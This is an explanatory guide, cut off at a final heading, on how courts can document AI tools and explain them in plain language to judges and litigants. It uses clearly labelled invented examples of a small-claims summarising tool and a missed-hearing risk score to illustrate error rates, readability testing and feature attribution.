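# Plain-language explanation and lifecycle documentation of AI systems for judges and users

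## Who supervises a court's AI system, and what they need to know

Plain-language explanation and lifecycle documentation let people who did not build an AI system supervise it. A plain-language explanation describes the system, or something it produced, in wording and structure that its intended readers can follow and use. Lifecycle documentation is the written record of the system from its first design to its retirement. The Action Committee's *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence in Court Processes*, a guide for Canadian judges and court administrators, includes design, development, deployment, decommissioning and data handling in that lifecycle. Any profession that buys its software from specialists needs both, but courts need them more than most because a judge has to answer personally for a decision and the losing party may challenge the reasons for it.

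### What courts use AI for

The Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) keeps a public catalogue of digital tools for the justice system. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, most of them European, including 51 added in 2025. Older entries tend to be ordinary digitalisation tools, while newer ones tend to use AI. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *Εφαρμογές ΤΝ στα δικαστικά συστήματα* (2026), which lists the entries as of 19 February 2026, has 70 under decision support, 43 under sorting, allocation and workflow, 37 under document search, and 17 under recording, transcription and translation. A tool can appear under more than one heading.

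Some of these tools do tasks well removed from the judgment itself. OLGA, a German system, sorts cases into categories and finds particular information across thousands of them (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*). Its first pilot, in 2022, dealt with appeals over diesel emissions, according to *Judge, AI*, a commentary by the law firm TSMP. Singapore's courts use AI for real-time transcription (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *Singapore AI Justice Atlas*). Ukraine has a searchable database of the legal positions in its Supreme Court's decisions. The database incorporates elements of generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content).

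Sweden uses a system called OxRec to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the example of a score that estimates the probability of severe or repeated violence by a partner, which a criminal court judge might consult before issuing a restraining order. In the Netherlands, the District Court of Rotterdam has run a pilot in which a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases. How hard a tool is to check depends on more than how advanced it is. A judge who doubts a transcript can play the recording, but nobody can check a risk score this way, because the event it predicts has not happened and the court's own order may prevent it.

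Language models account for much of the recent growth in courts' use of AI. In October 2025 CEPEJ asked 43 Council of Europe member states about generative AI through its network of national contacts, and 33 responded. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) reports that 46% of the 33 confirmed that their courts used it. Of those, 74% named off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% named tools tailored to their needs, with some naming both. They mostly mentioned summaries and editorial help, and none mentioned estimating the outcome of cases. The 46% covers only use that national contacts know of and report, so it probably misses judges and clerks who paste a file into a public chatbot without permission, which CEPEJ calls shadow AI.

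### The model and the system around it

When a judge complains that "the AI" got something wrong, the fault may lie in any of several parts of the system. An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the whole tool a person uses, made up of one or more models, data sources, instructions, an interface and settings.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, found no consistent boundary between an AI model and an AI system, and proposed one. For the neural networks now in common use, they define the model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how those numbers transform an input. In a language-model tool, the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that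 the tool's operator writes in advance, is outside the model because it contains nothing trained. A database from which the tool fetches documents to feed to the model is also outside it, as is the setting that governs how the tool picks each next word. Under recital 97 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which Sun and colleagues quote, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

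A court's AI tool can therefore change while the model stays the same. If a supplier rewrites the standing instructions or replaces the database of judgments, what judges see will change, and a test of the model alone would not reveal it. The distinction between the model and the tool built on it has already decided a criminal case in China, over obscene output from the chatbot application AlienChat. According to Sun and colleagues, the court placed the fault with the application's developers because components they had added to the underlying model had elicited the material.

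### Provider, deployer, judge and affected person

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official definitions. A provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, for payment or free. A deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. Public authorities can be either. A court administration that buys a finished product is a deployer and can expect the provider to explain it. If it commissions a tool and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider and has to write the explanations itself.

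The judge works within the deployer but does not answer to it for the content of a judgment. CEPEJ's guidelines leave judges exclusively responsible for every decision, whatever technology assisted them. An affected person is someone whose case or rights an AI-assisted decision concerns, such as a claimant or respondent.

These roles can overlap. In September 2025, the Singapore Judiciary announced a tool, developed with the company Harvey, that summarises the documents in small-claims cases (*New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users*). Magistrates received it first. Since 2 December 2025, people who represent themselves have had it as well (*Accessible justice in action*), so the same litigant is now both a user of the system and someone it affects. The tribunals hear more than 10,000 cases a year on average. The judiciary described its testing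 as extensive, but neither announcement gives an error rate, which a magistrate would want first in order to know how closely to check a summary.

### An invented small-claims tool

The following example and its figures are invented. A software company (the provider) supplies a court administration (the deployer) with a tool for small claims. The tool summarises each case file and suggests precedents (earlier decisions that may bear on the dispute), with the most relevant first. It consists of a language model that another firm trained, a database of past judgments, standing instructions and a screen that shows the judge the results. The claimants and respondents are the affected persons.

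Before release, the provider tested version 1.0 on 1,000 past files, of which 800 were typed and 200 were scanned from paper. It counted a result as correct when judges who had read the file agreed that the first suggested precedent was relevant to the dispute.

| Type of file | Files tested | First suggestion right | First suggestion wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
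| Scanned | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |

Scans made up a fifth of the files and produced half of the errors, so the overall 92% holds only for a court with the same mix of files as the test. If the tool does as well on each type of file as it did in the test, the expected share of right suggestions is 95% minus 15 percentage points times *s*, where *s* is the share of files that are scans. With the same version of the tool, that gives 92% for a court where a fifth of the files are scans and 87.5% for one where half are. These figures don't measure the summaries, which could omit a defence even when the suggested precedent is sound.

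In the EU, such a tool would be high-risk under the AI Act, a class for uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a system as high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case, identifies precedents and suggests how they apply, but not if it only searches a database by keyword or area of law. The Commission assesses the configuration as a whole, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by splitting a tool into modules that look harmless. High-risk systems have to meet testing and documentation requirements, most of which CEPEJ expects to apply from December 2027.

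### Four decisions

Supervising the small-claims tool involves four decisions: whether to use it for a given task, whether to accept a given output, whether to contest that output, and whether to stop using the tool. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which contains the AI Act's rule on human oversight, covers all but the third. The people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and halt the system. The rule leaves out contesting an output because that decision belongs mainly to litigants, whom deployers do not appoint.

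The court administration decides on use when it buys the tool, and the judge decides again for each file. CEPEJ's guidelines recommend that procedural law fix in advance when the system runs, so that judges need not switch it on, and that judges keep a right to opt out of AI suggestions. Both are possible if the tool runs by default and a judge can decline it, but a judge will seldom decline a default without knowing a reason to. To have such a reason, the judge needs to know the tool's intended purpose, which is the use and the conditions for which the provider means it, as well as its test results and known weaknesses. A system-level explanation, available before any case, describes what a system is for, how it generally works and how often it errs. With the figures above, a judge could reasonably use the small-claims tool for typed files and search for precedents by hand when the file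 is a scan. The decision is harder in courts that rely on a general-purpose assistant, because its provider is unlikely to have tested it on small claims at all. Sometimes users do not even know that there is a decision to make, because, as the Action Committee warns, search engines and videoconferencing platforms increasingly contain AI of which their users are unaware.

To decide whether to accept an output, a judge needs an output-level explanation, which is an account of why the system gave that particular output in that particular case. Knowing that the tool's first suggestion is right for 95% of typed files does not help a judge to recognise one of the other 5%. The judge needs to see which passages of the file led to the suggestion and to be able to open the precedent and read it. Metikoš and Van Domselaar describe one tool that lacks such explanations and one that offers them. ADELE,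 a pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict the outcome of cases, offers general information about itself but cannot explain a specific prediction. INACIA, a Brazilian system, labels a case as grounded in law, not grounded in law or inconclusive, and generates reasons for the label. These reasons may not describe what actually produced the label, which is a separate problem, known as faithfulness.

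The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that in April 2026 Microsoft's Copilot, working inside a secure institutional environment, included a non-existent municipality in a catalogue of real estate. Users can know that language models invent things and still not know which entry is invented, so they have to check. Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong output when the user could have noticed the error. CEPEJ's guidelines describe how a judge, impressed by a tool's speed and apparent accuracy, might stop consulting the case-law databases and the underlying documents.

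Litigants who want to contest an output begin with less information, since they may not know that a tool was used. Metikoš and Van Domselaar argue that someone who cannot tell why a system generated a certain text or legal argument cannot say whether it relied on correct and reasonable grounds. If the small-claims tool leaves a respondent's scanned letter out of its summary, the respondent needs to know that a summary existed and what it contained. Knowing that the tool makes more mistakes on scans would also help the respondent argue the point, so both levels of explanation matter. Secrecy can block either one. The Action Committee notes that people call a system a black box either because it is too complex for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret as proprietary. Better explanation techniques may make a complex system easier to follow, but overcoming secrecy requires disclosure.

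Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses *What goes into an explanation?* to separate outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result in a particular case, from process-based ones, which demonstrate that an organisation followed good practice in designing and running the system. Process-based explanations therefore require evidence of what people did, as well as a description of how the tool works. The ICO also expects staff, affected people and auditors to need different levels of detail, and an auditor will want the underlying records where a litigant may want a paragraph.

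Those records matter most for the decision to stop using a tool. A judge can abandon the tool in the middle of a case, and Article 14 requires a stop button or a similar procedure, but the administration decides whether to withdraw it from a court altogether. The administration could not learn that the tool has got worse from a description written at release or an explanation of one output. Documentation, the written record of a system's design, testing, limits, changes and operation, lets someone check later what happened and whether earlier statements still hold.

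Suppose that judges check 400 first suggestions from the small-claims tool and find 350 of them right, or 87.5%. If half the files were scans, this is exactly what the test predicts (190 of 200 typed files and 160 of 200 scans), and the tool has not changed. If only a fifth were scans, the test predicts 368, and the shortfall of 18 is probably too large to be chance. The administration can distinguish these cases only if someone recorded the type of each file, and it can look for a cause only if someone also recorded which version of the tool was running. Few courts are likely to have these records. According to CEPEJ's 2026 report, countries have not yet set up systematic ways of collecting and analysing data on the effects of their AI tools, so the decision to stop using a tool probably has the least evidence behind it of the four.

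## Describing the whole system in plain language

Even if a court administration keeps good records of its AI tool, few judges will read them. Most will see a page or two that they can open beside the case file. That explanation of the whole system has to give them enough information to decide whether to use the tool on that case.

### What counts as plain

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a text as plain if its wording, structure and design let its intended readers easily find what they need, understand it and use it. This definition, from the 2023 standard *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1), is wider than the short words and short sentences that people often take plain language to mean. The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* counts roughly 485 ideas in ISO 24495-1, of which only 7% concern the choice of words. The Federation,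 which started the project, describes the standard as guidance, so a provider cannot yet have a page certified against it.

The standard has four principles: readers get what they need, can easily find it, can easily understand it and can easily use it. A description of the invented small-claims tool could be entirely correct and still fail any of them. Ten pages on the design of the language model would give a judge nothing relevant to the case. A judge will probably miss the error rate for scans if it is in an annex, and one who finds it may not understand "top-1 precision of 0.80 on OCR-derived inputs", which means that the first suggestion was right for 80% of the files that software had converted from images into text. A judge could easily understand "Performance may vary with document quality" but could not act on it.

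When a document's audiences have conflicting needs, ISO gives priority to the primary audience, which for the page described here is the judge. Litigants who use a tool themselves, as they can in Singapore's small-claims tribunals, need a separate page. Some may need what ISO calls easy language, which is for people who have difficulty reading.

The part of the standard on legal communication, ISO's *Plain language* (2025), adds advice for texts that affect rights. It recommends that lawyers work with subject experts and plain-language specialists from the start, and that authors consider what happens if a reader misses something important. The warning about scans should be more prominent than the name of the software company, because a judge who misses the warning may rely on an irrelevant precedent, while missing the name does little harm.

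### What the description has to get right

A page can be easy to find, read and use but still misdescribe the tool. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this problem with four principles for systems that have to be explainable.

The first principle, explanation, requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or for how it works. Even a false or unintelligible reason would satisfy it. The second, meaningful, requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. The third, explanation accuracy, requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system works or why it produced an output. The fourth, knowledge limits, requires a system to operate only in the conditions its makers designed it for, and only when it is confident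 enough in its answer.

Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which concerns whether the output itself is right. Suppose the small-claims tool suggests a relevant precedent, but the provider's description says the tool weighs legal reasoning when it actually looks for texts that resemble the file. The explanation is wrong even though the suggestion is right. Two disputes about deposits, one for a flat and one for a car, can look alike as texts but be governed by different law, and a judge who believes the tool weighs legal reasoning has less reason to check later suggestions. Phillips and colleagues warn that an inaccurate explanation of a risk algorithm could lead to a miscarriage of justice. They also note that researchers had standard measures for decision accuracy but were still developing them for explanations.

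They illustrate knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. If someone gives it a picture of an apple, which is outside its subject, or a picture of a bird too blurred to identify, the program should decline to name a species and explain why. For the small-claims tool, the equivalents would be a criminal file and a faint scan. The tool as tested produces a first suggestion for every file, so the provider has to state the limits on the page, and the judge has to notice when a file falls outside them. This is a weaker safeguard than having the tool decline, because it works only if the judge has read the page and remembers it.

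The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) distinguishes process-based from outcome-based explanations, which helps to decide what belongs in a description of the whole system. Its guidance, which also draws on the Alan Turing Institute, applies the distinction to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Most process-based material suits a system-level explanation, while most outcome-based material concerns a single output. For data, the process-based part covers where the training and test data came from and how the developers checked their quality, and the outcome-based part covers which data went into one person's case. For performance, the process-based part includes the overall accuracy at testing, the reasons for choosing that measure and the arrangements for monitoring it. The ICO accepts that an organisation may be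 unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual.

The ICO describes responsibility as almost entirely a matter of process. The explanation should cover who does what at each stage, including outside suppliers, and how to reach the people who can review a decision. A contact point for a team is enough, without naming a particular official.

### Why "accuracy" misleads

Accuracy is the proportion of outputs that are correct, and it is the figure providers are most likely to quote. For a risk tool, it can leave out nearly everything a judge needs to know.

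Suppose 1,000 defendants are awaiting a hearing and 100 of them will miss it. A tool flags 70 of those 100 as likely to miss court. It also flags 180 of the 900 who will attend.

| | Will miss court | Will attend | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool correctly flags 70 people and correctly leaves 720 unflagged, so it is right about 790 of 1,000 people, or 79% accurate. But a judge with a flagged defendant wants to know how many flagged people miss court. Of the 250 people flagged, 70 (28%) miss court and the other 72% turn up. A tool that never flagged anyone would be useless, yet it would be right about 900 people and so 90% accurate.

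The flag is still informative. Only 30 of the 750 people without a flag miss court (4%), so flagged defendants, at 28%, are seven times as likely to miss it. A judge might think a 28% risk is enough to justify sending a reminder but not detaining anyone. A reader who has seen only "79% accurate" cannot make that judgment and may well think a flagged defendant has a 79% chance of missing court.

The tool flags 70% of the people who will miss court (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of those who will attend unflagged (its specificity). Of the people it flags, 28% do miss court (its precision). The ICO suggests giving people the confusion matrix, which is the table above, with guidance that makes it understandable. Experts can confuse these terms too. The ICO's guidance gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of a sensible choice, but higher precision means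 fewer false alarms. A provider usually raises precision by flagging fewer people, so the tool misses more of those who will not appear.

Precision also depends on the base rate, *b*, which is the share of defendants who miss court. If sensitivity stays at 70% and specificity at 80%, precision is 0.7*b* divided by (0.7*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)).

| Share who miss court | Accuracy | Flagged people who miss court |
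|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79.8% | 7% |
| 10% | 79% | 28% |
| 30% | 77% | 60% |

Accuracy falls slightly from the top row to the bottom, while a flag becomes about nine times as reliable. A court therefore cannot rely on a figure from another city without asking how often defendants there fail to appear, just as it could not rely on the small-claims tool's 92% without asking how many of its files are scans. Real figures, unlike those in the example, are also incomplete, because a provider can observe whether defendants attend only if a court has released them. Nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have come.

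The plainest way to report such a tool's results is in counts of people: "Of every 100 people the tool flags, about 28 miss court and 72 attend. Of every 100 it does not flag, about 4 miss court." The provider should also state where and when it measured these figures.

### From a sales paragraph to a judge's page

The small-claims tool might reach the court with a paragraph like this invented one:

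> Our judicial platform uses generative AI, trained on millions of documents and validated by legal experts, to analyze each dispute. It summarizes the case and identifies the most relevant precedents with 92% accuracy, to help judges make better-informed decisions faster while remaining in control.

Hardly any of this would help a judge decide whether to use the tool, and some of it is false. The test measured only whether the first suggested precedent was relevant, so it doesn't support "the most relevant". Nobody tested the summaries, so the provider has no basis for calling them "comprehensive". The legal experts were judges who assessed suggestions but did not validate the whole platform. "Trained on millions of documents" describes another firm's work on the language model. The 92% is a real result, but it doesn't show how much worse the tool does on scans.

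"Understand" is the most harmful word because it encourages a judge to treat the tool as a colleague who has read the file. Even careful writers find it hard to avoid. In its glossary for Canadian judges, the Action Committee describes large language models as trained to "understand, interpret, and produce textual output like a human". It then warns that it is inaccurate to say they think as humans do, but a hurried reader may not get that far.

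A page for the judge could replace the paragraph as follows.

| Heading | Text of the page |
|---|---|
| What the tool is for | Version 1.0 summarises the file in a small claim and suggests earlier judgments that may bear on it. Use it to find your way around a file before you read it. |
| When not to use it | Do not use it for other kinds of case, to judge whether a witness is truthful or to predict who will win. The provider has not tested it for any of these. Never use the summary in place of the file. |
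| What it reads | It reads the documents in the case file and a database of past judgments. It may miss handwriting, stamps and faint print in scans. It cannot suggest a judgment that is missing from the database. |
| How it produces a result | The tool searches the database for judgments that resemble the file. It passes the closest ones, with the file, to a language model, a program that builds text by predicting the next word or part of a word. The model writes the summary and puts the judgments in order. No step checks whether the summary matches the file, or whether a higher court has overturned a judgment. A summary can therefore read well and be wrong. |
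| How often it is wrong | Judges checked the first suggested judgment in 1,000 past files. It was irrelevant in 5 of every 100 typed files and 20 of every 100 scanned files. Nobody has measured errors in the summaries or in the later suggestions. |
| Who is responsible | You decide the case. The court's AI desk runs the tool and answers questions about it. The software company that supplies the tool corrects faults in it. Another firm trained the language model. |
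| If you are in doubt | Read the suggested judgment before you rely on it. If the file is a scan, search for precedents yourself as well. If the summary and the file differ, follow the file and report the error to the AI desk. You may leave the tool off in any case. |

The page is longer than the sales paragraph, but a judge can go straight to the relevant row. It reports errors instead of successes, and gives both error rates out of 100 so that the reader can easily see that errors are four times as common in scans. It leaves out the 92% figure because that wouldn't help a judge with one file.

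The page gives a reason for excluding certain uses. A judge who reads only "not for predicting outcomes" might take it as a lawyer's disclaimer. Adding "the provider has not tested it" gives the judge a fact about the tool that also applies to uses the page does not list. Providers will often be reluctant to say that the summaries are untested, since the summaries are what they sell. But the summary is the part a busy judge is most tempted to rely on, and without that statement, error rates for precedents alone would seem to cover the whole tool.

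The row on responsibility names several bodies because several built or run the tool. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, now archived, called for notices to identify both the entity using a system and whoever designed each component. A judge in a hurry needs to reach only one of them, so one contact point is enough. The formal instructions for use, which a provider writes for the deployer, will contain much more than this page.

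### Finding out whether judges understand it

The quickest check on such a page is a readability formula, which many word processors will run at the press of a button. The best known is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

score = 206.835 − 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 1.015 × (words per sentence)

The Flesch Reading Ease formula scores text using only the length of its words and sentences. Higher scores mean easier text, on a scale that nominally runs from 0 to 100. "The tool is right on most scans" and "The tool is wrong on most scans" both score 115, above the top of the scale, because each has seven words and seven syllables.

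*The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice* (Giles, 2026) traces the weakness to how Flesch calibrated the formula. He used the scores of schoolchildren who had answered questions on set passages in 1926. He admitted that children's test results were not the best criterion for general readability, but he had no comparable data on adults. Judges are very different readers from 1920s schoolchildren, and the words that give them trouble in a description of an AI tool are often short ones such as "token" or "prompt".

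A word's familiarity matters more than its length. In *Readability Formulas*, an article with Caroline Jarrett, Ginny Redish describes testing a revised lease on low-income tenants, most of whom struggled with reading. The revision had changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money", which scored better on every readability formula. The tenants read the new words more easily but did not know what they meant. They had to sound out "security deposit" but then knew exactly what it was. Similarly, a provider that replaced "precedent" with "old case" on the judge's page would improve the page's readability score but irritate the judges who read it.

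Rewriting a text to suit a readability formula does not seem to help readers. Redish recounts an experiment in which Tom Duffy and Paula Kabance compared a text with three edited versions, one with shorter sentences, one with simpler words, and one with both. The version with both changes scored as much as six school grades easier than the original, but readers understood it no better. When Leslie Olsen and Rod Johnson later examined the four texts, they found that the edits had destroyed the connections between sentences. A writer who cuts "because" to shorten a sentence also removes the reason. Richard Kern had reported in 1980 that lowering the grade score does not raise comprehension, according to Our Languages' *Readability formulas, programs and tools* (2022), a Canadian government blog post.

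Readability formulas are especially unreliable on a page made of headings and lists, like the one above. When Redish and Jarrett added a full stop to the end of each item in a five-item list, Microsoft Word's estimate fell from grade 12.0 to grade 8.2. Formulas still have a modest use as a warning, though a good score is not evidence that anyone understood the text. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports* advises writers with a bad score to look again at their long words and sentences and decide whether readers will understand them.

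To find out whether readers understand a description, someone has to ask them. The most developed routine for this comes from medicine, where European law requires that the leaflet in a packet of pills reflect consultation with patients. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) sets out the method in its *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* (2019). The company first decides which messages matter most for safe use and writes questions about them. An interviewer then gives the leaflet to people who might need the medicine but are unfamiliar with it, and asks them the questions face to face. The criterion is that 90% of literate adults can find the information and 90% of those can understand it, or 81% overall. In practice the regulator expects 8 of 10 participants to do both. Each question has to pass separately, so a leaflet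 cannot pass on a high average if nobody understood one of its warnings. If a question fails, the company revises the leaflet and tests it again.

Most of the skill in testing is in writing the questions. The MHRA rejects "Can you show me where the information on … is?" and "Who makes this medicine?", because people can answer by pointing at a line. It prefers to describe a situation, such as noticing unusual aches in your legs after starting the tablets, and ask what you would do. For the small-claims page, a tester might ask: "The respondent's defence is a handwritten letter that the registry has scanned. The tool's first suggestion looks useful. What do you do next?" If nine of ten judges find the row on errors, but only six of them answer that they would search for precedents themselves, the page has failed on that question and the wording about scans needs work. The testers should leave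 out judges who helped to choose the tool, for the same reason that the MHRA excludes health professionals.

Testing a document on ten readers can reveal a confusing sentence, but the group is too small to measure reliably how well judges in general understand the document. Suppose a question passes when at least eight of the ten answer it correctly. If only 60% of all judges would answer correctly, the question would still pass about one time in six. If 81% would, it would fail about three times in ten. Repeated rounds of testing reduce the risk of passing a question that too few judges understand, and ISO recommends continuing to evaluate a document while people use it. Interviews also record what judges say they would do, while the experiments on judges and lay users examine how judges act with a full caseload.

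Courts that want one template for all their tools would have to test the template as well. In *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) studied the headings that European law prescribes for medicine leaflets, and found that their own new template made information easier to find. They concluded that headings need careful wording and that each translation needs its own test. A court system with several official languages therefore could not assume that a page that works in one language will work in another.

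### Whether simplifying falsifies

An engineer could object that the judge's page is untrue because it leaves out how the tool works. The page says that the tool searches for judgments that "resemble" the file, but the tool might do this by converting each text into a long list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then measuring the distance between lists. "Predicting the next word" likewise leaves out almost everything that makes a language model work. Phillips and colleagues accept that a brief explanation can be clear without fully characterising the system, and that a detailed one can be accurate but useless to its audience. They also think that different audiences can need different accounts. In their example, a professor of neuroscience explains a finding to a colleague in technical detail and to friends and parents very differently.

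A plain-language page can leave out a detail if learning it would not change what readers do, but it should not give them a false belief. A judge who learned about the lists of numbers would use the tool no differently, so the page can omit them. But if the page described the search as one for the same words, the judge would expect the tool to miss a judgment about a "lessor" whenever the file speaks of a "landlord", and would plan searches around a fault that the tool may not have. The provider and the judge may disagree about what can be left out, because the provider knows the detail and the judge knows the work. That is a practical reason for them to write the page together. The White House framework allowed simplification if it was done in a "scientifically supportable way", with error ranges where appropriate.

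Layers of detail answer part of the objection. ISO suggests dividing a legal document into visibly separate layers for different readers, using panels, side-notes or separate sections. Its example is someone who buys car insurance based on price and cover, later checks who may drive the car, and later still has to make a claim. Because the layers belong to one document, the same people write, approve and maintain them together, which avoids separate versions for different readers.

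A second layer under the small-claims page could give the counts behind the rates and explain what the judges in the test treated as relevant. It could also note that, allowing for chance in a test of that size, the true rates are probably between 4% and 7% for typed files and between 15% and 26% for scans. This layer would be optional, so a judge could stop at "20 of every 100" while a lawyer preparing a challenge could read the details.

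Most judges will read only the top layer, so that layer has to be true on its own. If the provider promised "comprehensive" summaries on the page and disclosed in a note underneath that nobody had tested them, the layers would make matters worse, because the provider could point to the note afterwards. Large language models are black boxes, too complex for anyone to follow fully, so a reader who opened every layer would learn how engineers built and tested the model but would not find a complete account of why it writes what it writes. The provider should state this on the page if a judge might otherwise assume that the full explanation exists somewhere.

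The White House framework set a stricter standard for high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, calling for only fully transparent models, whose behaviour the designers can explain in advance. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, as Phillips and colleagues report, likewise argues for avoiding black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless no interpretable model can match their accuracy. This is realistic for a tool that predicts missed hearings. If it adds up points for a few factors, such as earlier absences, the provider can print the whole calculation on the judge's page without simplifying it. The small-claims tool summarises respondents' letters, which a points table cannot do, so a court that wants it has to accept a partial description and check the summaries against the files.

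## Explaining a single output

The error rates on the judge's page describe the small-claims tool as a whole. To assess the suggestion on the screen, the judge needs an explanation of that specific output.

*Evidence-based Explanation to Promote Fairness in AI systems* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2020) adopts three questions from Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues for explaining a decision: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Feature attribution addresses the first question, counterfactuals the second, and comparison with past cases the third. Tools that work on text can also cite passages, set out arguments or use a language model to write reasons.

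### Dividing a score among its factors

The simplest case is a tool that adds up points. Suppose that an invented tool predicts missed hearings with this formula:

score = 2 × (missed hearings) + 3 × (pending charge) + 1 × (under 23)

The tool codes a pending charge as 1 and its absence as 0, and it also codes age as 1 or 0. It labels a defendant "high" at 6 points or more. A 30-year-old with two missed hearings and a pending charge gets 4 points for the hearings, 3 for the charge, and 0 for age, for a total of 7 and a label of "high".

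Feature attribution divides an output among the factors that went into it, which developers call features. A factor's contribution can only be measured by comparison with another defendant, such as the average one. Suppose defendants have missed 0.5 hearings on average, 40% have a pending charge and 20% are under 23. The average score is then 2.4. Each factor contributes its points multiplied by the difference between this defendant's value and the average.

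| Factor | Points | This defendant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearings | 2 each | 2 | 0.5 | +3.0 |
| Pending charge | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | +1.8 |
| Under 23 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 4.6, which is the gap between the average score of 2.4 and the defendant's score of 7. The defendant received no points for age, but age contributes −0.2 because the average defendant receives 0.2 points for it. A judge could easily misread that −0.2 as a deduction.

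The score is a sum, so it is easy to divide among the factors, but the label is harder to divide because it flips at 6 points. Developers often use a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. They add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the output changes when each factor is added. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the factors in the set *S* are present, the share of factor *i* is the average, over all orders, of *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*), where *S* contains the factors added before *i*.

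The label can be explained by comparing the defendant with someone who has no missed hearings, no pending charge and is over 23. The missed hearings give 4 points and the charge gives 3, so neither produces the label alone, but together they do. When factors are added one at a time, whichever of these two is added second gets the credit for the label, and each is second in half of the possible orders. The Shapley shares are therefore one half for the hearings, one half for the charge and nothing for age. In the table, the hearings count for much more than the charge. Both attributions are correct, but the table explains the score relative to an average defendant, while these shares explain the label relative to a defendant with no points. A provider that prints only a bar chart of "main factors" leaves out which output is being explained and what the defendant is being compared with, and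 readers need both to interpret the chart.

A model with 20 factors has more than a million possible combinations of them, so software usually estimates each factor's share from a sample. The software also has to fill in values for the factors it has "removed", and can end up averaging over people who could not exist, such as a defendant with several missed hearings and no earlier case.

Developers can probe a model from outside even when nobody can see inside it. Metikoš and Van Domselaar describe a well-known method called LIME, which changes the input slightly, records the output, and builds a simple model that imitates the opaque one near that case. The simple model may not hold for other cases. For the defendant with 7 points, being under 23 would not change the label, so a probe of the label would find that age does not matter. For a defendant with one missed hearing and a pending charge,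 who has 5 points, being under 23 decides the label. Metikoš and Van Domselaar also describe the "Rashomon effect", in which several plausible explanations of one opaque model contradict each other.

Even a perfect attribution does not show whether the input facts are true. If the register lists a hearing as missed when the court had cancelled it, the +3.0 accurately describes a calculation based on a false fact.

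### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, say people find this natural because someone who asks why a thing happened usually means why it happened instead of what they expected. For the defendant with 7 points, one fewer missed hearing would give 5 and no pending charge would give 4, and either change would remove the label. Being under 23 would give 8 and leave the label in place. Prajescu and Confalonieri call this last kind of explanation semi-factual, because it describes a fact that could have been different without changing the result.

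The defence can use counterfactuals directly. If the defendant was in hospital on one of the two dates and the court corrects the register, the label no longer applies. Disputing the defendant's age would not help. How judges react to counterfactuals is a separate question for experiments.

The main weakness is the choice of which counterfactual to show. The "smallest" change depends on how change is measured, and having no pending charge is a different kind of change from having attended a hearing, however many points each carries. The provider can list every possibility when there are three factors, but with three hundred it has to select, and its selection steers the reader towards some facts and away from others. Facts also tend to change together. For example, a defendant without the pending charge might not be before the court. A counterfactual also does not explain why the threshold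 is 6.

A rule can be easier to use than a single counterfactual. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe LORE, a method that probes a model's inputs and outputs to produce a decision rule for the case, along with rules for what would change the result. For the points tool, the decision rule might be "two or more missed hearings and a pending charge: high", and a rule for changing the result might be "at most one missed hearing and aged 23 or over: not high". A reader who sees only examples has to work out that boundary alone. But a rule extracted this way only approximates the model, and it may fail for defendants unlike the one it explains.

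Counterfactual explanations are hard to interpret for text. If deleting a sentence from a respondent's letter makes the small-claims tool suggest a different precedent, the sentence affected the suggestion, but perhaps through its vocabulary rather than its legal content. The finding is more useful to a tester looking for faults than to a judge deciding a case.

### Similar past cases

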